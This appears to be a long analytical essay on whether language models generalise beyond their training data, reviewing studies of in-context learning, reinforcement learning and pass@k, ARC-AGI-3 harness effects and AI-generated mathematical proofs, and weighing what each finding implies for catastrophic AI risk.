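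Averaging away error would help attackers less, because it works when many people have written about a subject and made different mistakes. Few people publish detailed accounts of making biological weapons, and if they all leave out the same practical knowledge, averaging cannot restore it. The conditions are much better for common skills such as writing software or running a business. Averaging there could produce a model that resembles a worker who is competent in every field and rarely performs poorly, which is roughly what the arguments from numbers and from gradual loss of control require.

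The claim would not rule out superhuman performance either. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by training on games it played against itself, and its network may well have only interpolated among those games. Wherever a developer can generate good attempts and score them automatically, the range of the training data expands as training continues, and the model can still be only interpolating within it.

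Treating the parrot claim as a reason for calm can also do harm. Gyges gives the example of the Chinese government, which reportedly uses language models in minority languages to watch and control ethnic minorities. Someone convinced that such systems cannot work has no reason to oppose them. To conclude from either claim that AI cannot cause a catastrophe, a critic would need to show that nothing catastrophic is close to what people have already written or to what a developer can train a model to practise, and neither the octopus argument nor the convex hull argument gives any reason to believe that.

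## Controlled experiments on what training adds

The octopus and convex hull arguments are about what a model could learn in principle. The researchers in Bath and Darmstadt who concluded in 2024 that language models pose no existential threat relied on experiments instead. They investigated where emergent abilities come from and attributed them to in-context learning.

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) gave Llama 3 70B, in a version trained only to predict the next word, the examples 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20. It then answered 12 when asked for 8 + 3, so it had picked up from two examples that it should add one to every sum. Harish Tayyar Madabushi also worked on the 2024 study, whose team ran about 1,000 experiments on base models like this one and on instruction-tuned models. Base models could not solve the test tasks, such as working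 out from clues which of five coloured books is leftmost, unless the prompt contained examples. Instruction-tuned models could solve many tasks without examples, but these were largely the tasks that in-context learning could already solve.

### From in-context learning to "no existential threat"

Tayyar Madabushi, in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, argues from these results that the technology is safe. His post, together with the announcement by the University of Bath, gives an argument with six premises:

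1. Base models solve the tasks that supposedly show emergent abilities only when the prompt contains examples.
2. Instruction-tuned models solve largely the same tasks without examples, so they probably use the same mechanism.
3. In-context learning, memory and fluency therefore explain what the models can do, without any emergent reasoning.
4. A model that works this way needs explicit instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, so it cannot reason, plan or acquire new skills on its own.
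5. Larger models will follow instructions better, but are very unlikely to gain complex reasoning.
6. Only a model that acquired such skills on its own could threaten humanity's existence.

The conclusion is that language models pose no existential threat.

The experiments support the first premise and make the second plausible. Both kinds of model would solve many of the same tasks if they used the same mechanism, but they would also do so if some tasks were easier than others regardless of mechanism.

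The third premise explains emergent abilities but does not rule them out. Bonial and colleagues report that, in the study's account, in-context learning becomes more powerful as models grow, until at some critical point the models can solve a particular task. An ability that appears this way is still emergent if nobody knew the critical point in advance. Developers can't tell from the mechanism alone which task the next model will master, so the experiments do not justify the announcement's description of language models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

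The fourth premise is true of a model that waits for a person to type something. But the need for clear instructions does not protect against a malicious user who can write them. And when a developer runs a model as an agent, the model writes a plan that the software feeds into the next prompt, so the model gets explicit instructions that no human wrote. Tayyar Madabushi also warns that a system that follows instructions without reasoning can produce output that fits the instructions but makes no sense. This flaw does not make the system safe, and it is a reason to keep the system away from anything important.

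The fifth premise is a forecast. The study appeared in August 2024, shortly before companies began to release models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The headline of TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), the other university's notice about the study, is more cautious, describing complex thinking as "not (yet) possible". Tayyar Madabushi allows that "a completely different technology" might be dangerous one day, but he does not settle whether a language model with reinforcement learning and tools would count as such a technology.

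No test of a language model could establish the sixth premise, because it concerns what a catastrophe requires. Karnofsky's argument from numbers and Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual loss of control both apply even if developers trained the relevant abilities on purpose. The study does count against the more specific fear that a model will develop dangerous reasoning merely because its developers made it larger. Gurevych makes a similar point in her own summary, saying the evidence does not support the supposed emergence of complex thinking skills linked to specific threats.

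### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo doubt emergent abilities for a different reason. In a 2023 paper cited by Bonial and colleagues, they argued that many sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its score is p¹⁰. Raising p from 50 to 80 percent lifts the score from 0.1 to 11 percent, and raising p to 95 percent lifts it to 60 percent. On a graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model's accuracy on each token improved steadily.

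If this is right, developers could see some abilities coming by giving models partial credit on tests. But the danger may still arrive suddenly, because many harmful tasks are all or nothing. A ten-step procedure for making a toxin may be worthless if one step is wrong, so a model's value to an attacker would jump with the all-or-nothing score even if the partial-credit score rose smoothly.

### Between parroting and reasoning

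Bonial and colleagues now defend a view they call context-directed extrapolation. On this view, a model learns many expectations, which they call priors, from its training data, and the prompt directs the model to the relevant ones. In a base model, the examples in the prompt do this. After instruction tuning, a plain request can do it too.

This view attributes more ability to models than the parrot claim does. After one example defining the invented phrase "winking at pringles" as indulging in frivolity, models correctly interpreted new uses of it, which could not have been in their training data. Models can also continue patterns of random tokens. If B followed A earlier in the prompt, they will output B after a later A. But they do this less well when the tokens were rare in the training data, so even a skill that looks completely general depends partly on what training covered.

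Bonial and colleagues describe the limits using a scale from educational research that starts with remembering, understanding and applying. They think language models reach understanding but not application. A student who understands what a verb is can explain it and recognise familiar verbs. A linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unknown language is applying that knowledge, because nobody has pointed out the pattern. Part of their evidence is a test in which children aged 9 to 11 had to spot social blunders, such as telling a host who has made apple pie that one dislikes it. The children scored 0.82 on average and the best models 0.4. Those models were versions of Flan-T5, which Google released in 2022, so the comparison is a poor guide to current models.

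The theory predicts that rewording a prompt without changing the task should affect the results more than keeping the prompt's surface form and disrupting the cue that selects the right prior. This is puzzling, because if the cue selects the prior, disrupting it should do the most damage. The theory also predicts that when priors are weak, models will perform very unevenly on tests of application, even if they do well on tests of memory and understanding. The examples that Bonial and colleagues give fit this second prediction, but they come largely from studies published before it, so they only weakly confirm it.

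Bonial and colleagues also say their account would be incomplete if a model could still apply its knowledge after adversarial changes to the prompt had ruled out any help from training priors. Few critics of language models commit to a test like this. It is hard to run on a commercial model, however, because outsiders rarely know what the model was trained on.

Bonial and colleagues restrict the theory to models that only process text. They exclude agents, models with tools and hybrids with other software, because feedback and explicit computation can change a system's abilities. They also count expectations that a model picks up in post-training as priors, so the theory does not limit what a developer can add. Someone could accept the whole theory and still fear an agent that a company had trained to break into computers. The 2024 conclusion therefore does not extend to the systems that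 most worry people who fear a catastrophe.

### Changed tasks and controlled training data

One way to rule out memory is to change a familiar task slightly. In a 2024 study described by Bonial and colleagues, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked models to do arithmetic in base nine, among other tasks. In base nine, 5 + 7 is written as 13 instead of 12, because the 1 stands for nine. Someone who understood carrying would need only a small adjustment. The models did clearly worse on the changed tasks, and Wu and colleagues concluded that much of their skill was tied to the usual version of each task. The models still did better than chance, so some of the skill carried over. These were the largest models of their time, but they came before the training in long reasoning that is now common, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

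Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, went further and controlled the entire training set. Their texts were strings of letters, which could be changed by two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The model has to carry out two operations in a row and write down the intermediate step. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights from scratch on these problems, so they knew exactly what lay outside the training distribution.

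The models got 100 percent of the problems completely right when the test used the same combinations of operations as the training. They got 0.01 percent right when it combined familiar operations in a new way, and none when it included an operation missing from the training. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, because they added or removed letters to reach four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

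Some of these failures are only partial. The two operations give the same result in either order (CCYRN for APPLE), and models trained on one order and tested on the other got the final answer right every time. They scored zero because they wrote down the intermediate step for the wrong order. This is good evidence that a model's written reasoning may not match the problem it was given, but these models had not lost the ability to solve the problem. The models did fail on the other new combinations, where they described the steps correctly but gave a wrong answer.

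Training in the artificial world also put little pressure on the models to learn anything general. In one experiment, the training covered three of the four possible pairs of operations and the test used the fourth. Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that models will combine skills freely after training on an enormous number of mixtures, far more than the three used here. To address this kind of objection, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on their letter problems and found similar trends. They acknowledge that the puzzles may not capture the richness of natural language.

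They also offer a theorem, which says that with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible error on one example, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no examples in common. The theorem limits how badly a model can do on a test that resembles its training, but it does not show that a model must do badly on a different one. Once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals B, so the formula allows anything from perfect success to total failure. A test containing only sums left out of training has a Δ of 1, and so does a test in an unknown field of science.

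Another of their results matters more for risk because it means a developer could remove this limit in the next version. When they fine-tuned a model on data with only about 3 examples of the new kind in every 20,000, it quickly learned to handle the new operations.

Zhao and colleagues trained their models only by imitation, and newer experiments suggest that this was part of the problem. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to update data structures, such as lists and search trees, on problems of length 5 to 10 and then tested them on lengths up to 30. A model that had learned by imitating worked solutions did well at the lengths it had practised and much worse on longer problems, much as Zhao and colleagues would expect. With reinforcement learning, the model did better on the longer problems.

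### Many tries before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only brings out old ones. The usual way to find out is to let the model try each problem many times. A measure called pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers generate n answers, count the number of correct ones, c, and calculate

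pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. If one answer in ten is correct, for example, pass@5 is 50 percent. The score for a test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 is a rough measure of what it can do at all.

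In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems. They tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the same collection, and on a separate set, MATH500. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

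| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the chance that a model's first answer was right. It barely changed the share of problems the model could solve in 256 tries, and that share eventually fell. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19, while the base model solved those and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model, however, did extend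 the range of problems a model could solve.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on the first try by 2.1 percentage points, but its success rate within 64 tries fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

The training algorithm itself provides a likely reason. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that common methods have the model attempt each problem several times and give each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each reward rᵢ with the average for the group:

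Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Training makes attempts like those with a positive A more likely and attempts like those with a negative A less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its A is about 2.6 and each of the others has an A of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of its tries will have at least one success in about 15 percent of groups of eight, so it can improve. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries will almost never have a success to learn from.

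Two details weaken Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Between steps 150 and 450, one-try success rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new problems from the same collection. Much of the later training therefore taught the model about those 2,000 problems, which may be why its range narrowed. Some of the base model's successes also involve luck. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems by hand for this reason, but one of the two solutions they print as examples of the base model's correct reasoning contains two arithmetic mistakes. The model adds 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 + 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, and it reaches the correct answer of 73. The method was sound, but a model with 256 tries has many chances to get lucky in this way.

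Cai and colleagues also found a way to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They first identified problems that the model could barely solve, or not at all, in 256 tries. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these, the first model trained on them, and reinforcement learning then made the new approaches reliable. After three rounds, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries) was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than in the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The results cover five models of 7 or 8 billion weights and three mathematics tests. The new ideas may have come from the stronger model, so this does not show that reinforcement learning can produce new approaches. But a developer could extend a model's abilities with a few dozen worked solutions, which human experts might write if no stronger model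 is available.

The amount of training may matter too. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project, as evidence that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually take a model past its starting point. They also note that their models answered in a single attempt, without feedback from an environment that would let them revise their work. AlphaGo Zero was not limited by its starting point, but it chose among a few hundred legal moves, while a language model chooses among vastly more possible texts and depends on its earlier training to find sensible ones.

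### Putting learned skills together

Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and code, which are common in pre-training data, so the base models may already have learned most of what they needed. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used invented functions that change strings of letters. They first taught a model to work out f(x) and g(x) separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined functions. The model learned to handle combinations it had never practised, including some with more than two functions. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not produce this ability. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the negative results from pass@k hold only on tasks where the base model already does well.

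Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in a number game where the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training and produce solutions with new structures. They remained weak at some structures, especially those nested to the right, such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)). Balanced structures, such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2), were easier to learn.

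Other results are less favourable. He and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single operations gave little or no help with tasks that required a sequence of different ones. On tasks where the model had to work on separate branches and then merge the results, accuracy quickly fell to nearly zero, although the model performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. Training on the combined tasks improved its performance on them and usually maintained or improved its skill at the single operations. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that, for a model that had learned several algebra operations separately, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems did not help at all unless its earlier training had included some chains of two.

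Yuan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on single functions does not teach a model to combine them, so they agree with He and colleagues that the training must include combinations. They still disagree about whether a model needs examples of combining before reinforcement learning starts. Cai and colleagues' explanation may account for this disagreement. Training can build on occasional successes if the first combined problems are easy enough, but not if they start at three to five parts and the model fails every attempt.

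This is somewhat reassuring about catastrophic risk, because a model that has learned biology and logistics separately will not necessarily be able to run a project that needs both. But companies want agents that can carry out long and varied tasks, which gives them good reason to train models on combinations of skills. Yuan and colleagues also found that a model's skill at combining carried over to a different task where it knew only the separate parts. If that holds outside their artificial setting, training a model only on harmless combinations could also make it better at harmful ones.

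### Reliability as a new ability

Suppose the most pessimistic reading of the pass@k results is correct, and reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable at what they could already do. That could still make them much more dangerous. Take a model that succeeds at some step on 2 percent of its tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 256 succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%

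Reinforcement learning that raises the success rate to 90 percent adds less than one percentage point to pass@256, the probability that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds.

Now suppose that a task consists of twenty such steps and the model gets one try at each. The chance that it completes the task is

- before training, 0.02²⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁴
- after training, 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

The first model would almost never finish, while the second would finish about one time in eight. If a researcher gave both models 256 tries at the whole task, the first would still fail and the second would almost certainly succeed, so pass@256 would now show a new ability. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends partly on whether researchers test single steps or whole tasks.

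Real steps are not independent. A model with an average success rate of 2 percent may always solve 2 percent of problems and never solve the others, in which case more tries would not help. A mistake can also spoil every later step. He and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where accuracy fell much more sharply on sequences of operations than on single ones.

An unreliable model can sometimes succeed without further training if something checks its work. Suppose a program checks each step for the model that succeeds on 2 percent of tries, and allows it up to 256 tries per step. The model then has a 99.4 percent chance of passing each step, and completes all twenty about 89 percent of the time (0.994²⁰). Attackers can sometimes work this way when the target is a computer, by testing code on a private copy as often as necessary. Where a failed attempt alerts the defenders or destroys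 the materials, the attacker needs a model that gets each step right the first time.

Reliability also matters to an attacker who cannot judge the answers. A novice who asked the 2 percent model for a dangerous laboratory procedure 256 times would get about five correct answers, without knowing which ones they were. The problem would count as solved under pass@256, which is calculated on the assumption that somebody can recognise a correct answer. After training, the first answer would have a 90 percent chance of being correct, so the novice could follow it without judging it.

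## Results on new puzzles and open mathematical problems

Zhao and colleagues knew what their models hadn't been trained on because they had written the training data. Outsiders can't choose the training data for the largest commercial models, but they can test those models on newly designed games or on questions that had no known answer when training ended, such as open mathematical problems.

Ordinary tests, or benchmarks, suffer from contamination, meaning that their questions and answers spread across the web and end up in training data. A later model may then score well from memory. An unsolved problem avoids this only until somebody publishes a solution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, expects contamination to affect its own benchmark of open problems over time, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Its remedy is to leave out problems solved before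 a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest.

A model can copy known methods even when a problem has no existing answer to copy. Some problems thought to be open also have answers that people have forgotten. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and Scientific American reports that AI tools helped to get about 100 of them marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to 11 more. This work was useful, but it was retrieval, an ability that critics of language models have never disputed.

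First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, used ten research problems that the organisers had already solved, and they withheld the solutions until the models had tried. The results were mixed, and Scientific American reported that the models readily produced confident proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

### Games without instructions

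ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests that grew out of Chollet's puzzles. Players get no instructions. They have to try moves, work out how those moves change the screen, infer the goal from occasional rewards, and plan how to reach it. The games assume only basic knowledge people already have. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and humans can solve every game. The score takes account of how many actions a player needs, so a program gains little by trying everything.

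When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent by the foundation's revised figures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores, 0.43 and 0.18 percent, for two models tested that spring. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for OpenAI's September flagship model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent.

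The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps the notes a model writes but discards the rest of its reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work.

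Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting, far above its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 percent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up keeps comparisons fair. Many news reports later compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores came from different harnesses.

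The Standard figure is therefore better for measuring progress since March, but the higher figure is more relevant for judging danger, because anyone who puts a model to work will give it the best memory available. Earlier models may also have been more capable than their low scores on the Standard harness suggested. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims near-perfect play by Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16 percent. However, the developer is reporting on its own product, and a harness can contain hints that its makers picked up from the games.

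Astra's records of its play suggest that it learned as it played. It invented a shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards, then added programs for combat, for the guards' patrols and for comparing its predictions with what happened. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

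This is evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation, because the rules of each game were new to the model. The comparison is with the typical member of the public who finished the level, so the result does not show superhuman performance. The rise since March involves different models, so it reflects further training at least as much as generalisation. ARC Prize publishes some of the games, and developers could have trained on those and on imitations of them.

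ARC Prize says that Astra has made meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The foundation defines such intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Open mathematical problems are a harder test, because nobody knows in advance whether a solution is within reach. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt each at every problem, with 72 hours and $300 of computation per attempt. The models had no internet access, but they had a library of 476,000 mathematics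 papers dated up to 2022. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
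|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Only the first two count towards the benchmark score. Each successful attempt cost little, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra made 172 attempts at the remaining problems and failed every time. If each of those attempts had a 5 percent chance of success, the probability of 172 failures would be 0.95¹⁷², or about 0.015 percent. With a 1 percent chance, it would be about 18 percent. So an average chance of 5 percent on the remaining problems is unlikely, but a smaller chance is possible.

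Having to write proofs in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because it had to derive an established theorem that the written proof could cite. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money before finishing the formal version.

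Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running record of the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. Astra found five of these solutions and cannot have memorised them, because the record shows that the training data of every model tested ended by June, before the first solution appeared.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had posed the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore published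 results on roughly 9 percent of the problems.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent. Only 21 percent of the results are counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by a long search, whereas a general proof needs an argument that covers every case. OpenAI supplied its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders cannot reconstruct how the model found the rest.

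About 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet done this second check. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts after readers found a sign error, and revised 14 others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* also reports. These 17 manuscripts are about 2 percent of the collection, but few people could have read much of it in four days.

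Specialists have since worked through the most celebrated result, which concerns prime numbers. Another, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, was still unchecked in late November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as saying that the result simplifies his work, but that he does not know whether anyone understands the proof.

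### A proof about prime numbers

The result on primes concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of s. The function equals zero at infinitely many points in the strip where the real part of s lies between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all of these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

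The zeros matter because they control how evenly the primes are spread. Let ψ(x) be a count of the primes and their powers up to x, in which each power of a prime p counts as log p. Then

ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ / ρ − small terms

where the sum runs over the zeros ρ. The first term, x, is the smooth prediction, and each zero adds an error. If a zero has real part β, its error grows like x^β. A zero far to the right would therefore mean large irregularities among the primes.

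Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros of the Riemann zeta function only in a sliver at the edge of the critical strip, and that sliver narrows with height. OpenAI's model produced a 199-page proof that no zero in the strip has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/8 either. This limits the error in the estimated count of primes up to 10⁸⁰ to roughly 10⁷⁰, leaving aside smaller factors. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10⁴⁰. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1, implies most of what mathematicians wanted from the full hypothesis.

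Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts who studied the proof found no new concepts in it. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose earlier techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues say the paper presenting the proof introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors. They also say the paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

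This proof shows superhuman performance more clearly than it shows the other three meanings of a new capability. Number theorists had tried for generations to find a proof and failed. One mathematician said in The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. But the result doesn't mean the model is better than every mathematician at every problem. OpenAI also says that the proof did not come from its standard procedure, so three hours of computation is probably a poor guide to the resources it took.

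The proof also shows some out-of-distribution generalisation. No training text contained it, though the papers whose methods it combines were public and may well have been in the training data. Arora and Goyal's theory of combined skills would predict such a combination, but does not guarantee it at this level of difficulty. A critic who follows Chollet could still call the proof interpolation, but interpolation would then include solving problems that defeated the world's experts, so a model limited to it could still pose much of the risk.

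It is unclear whether the ability was emergent. To tell, one would need to know how smaller versions of the model did on the same problem and whether OpenAI had trained the model for this kind of work. Further training probably played a large part. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of another theorem in 2016, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger version and saw little progress. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof from one of its models. Yuen says the proof starts where his paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy, using techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew.

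In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Anthropic researchers soon cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter version and the software found no errors.

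If every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8. In that case, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis for the zeta function is true even if OpenAI's proof contains an error.

Alpöge's result is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. He worked with Claude for months, although he says in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft without AI. Mathematicians are still examining it, but if it is correct, a person reached the same result.

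### Originality and credit

An original proof cannot have been copied whole, as people who think models go beyond their training argue, but parts of it may have an unacknowledged source. After OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that one of them, on packing spheres, reused an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it. A mathematician at Cambridge made a similar complaint about another result. The newsletter writer mvidmar, who reports both claims, observes that the mathematicians found the borrowing by reading, because a proof checker cannot detect borrowed ideas.

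Unpublished work raises the same difficulty. In September, OpenAI said that its internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a resulting worry that researchers may not be able to safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The dispute also matters for measuring what models can do, because a test counts as new only if the testers know everything the model received, including what users typed into it.

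These results can still be new even if some of their steps are borrowed. Mathematicians also build on each other's arguments, and failing to cite a source is poor scholarship but little evidence about whether the rest is original. The result on the unit distance problem is stronger evidence of originality. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

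Discoveries outside mathematics could raise the same doubt. Suppose a company announces that its model has found a new enzyme, but a laboratory then says it was already studying the enzyme and had given the model its results. The model may have contributed analysis, but the discovery would be poor evidence that a model can find something new in biology without being led to it.

### Fields without a quick check

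Critics have a good explanation for why models made progress in mathematics first. A computer can often check whether a proof is correct, and developers can use the result to train a model by reinforcement learning. Games also respond immediately to every move. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding, because that ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Gary Marcus, who has long doubted how well models generalise, called the unit distance result "clearly impressive" but urged scepticism in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026).

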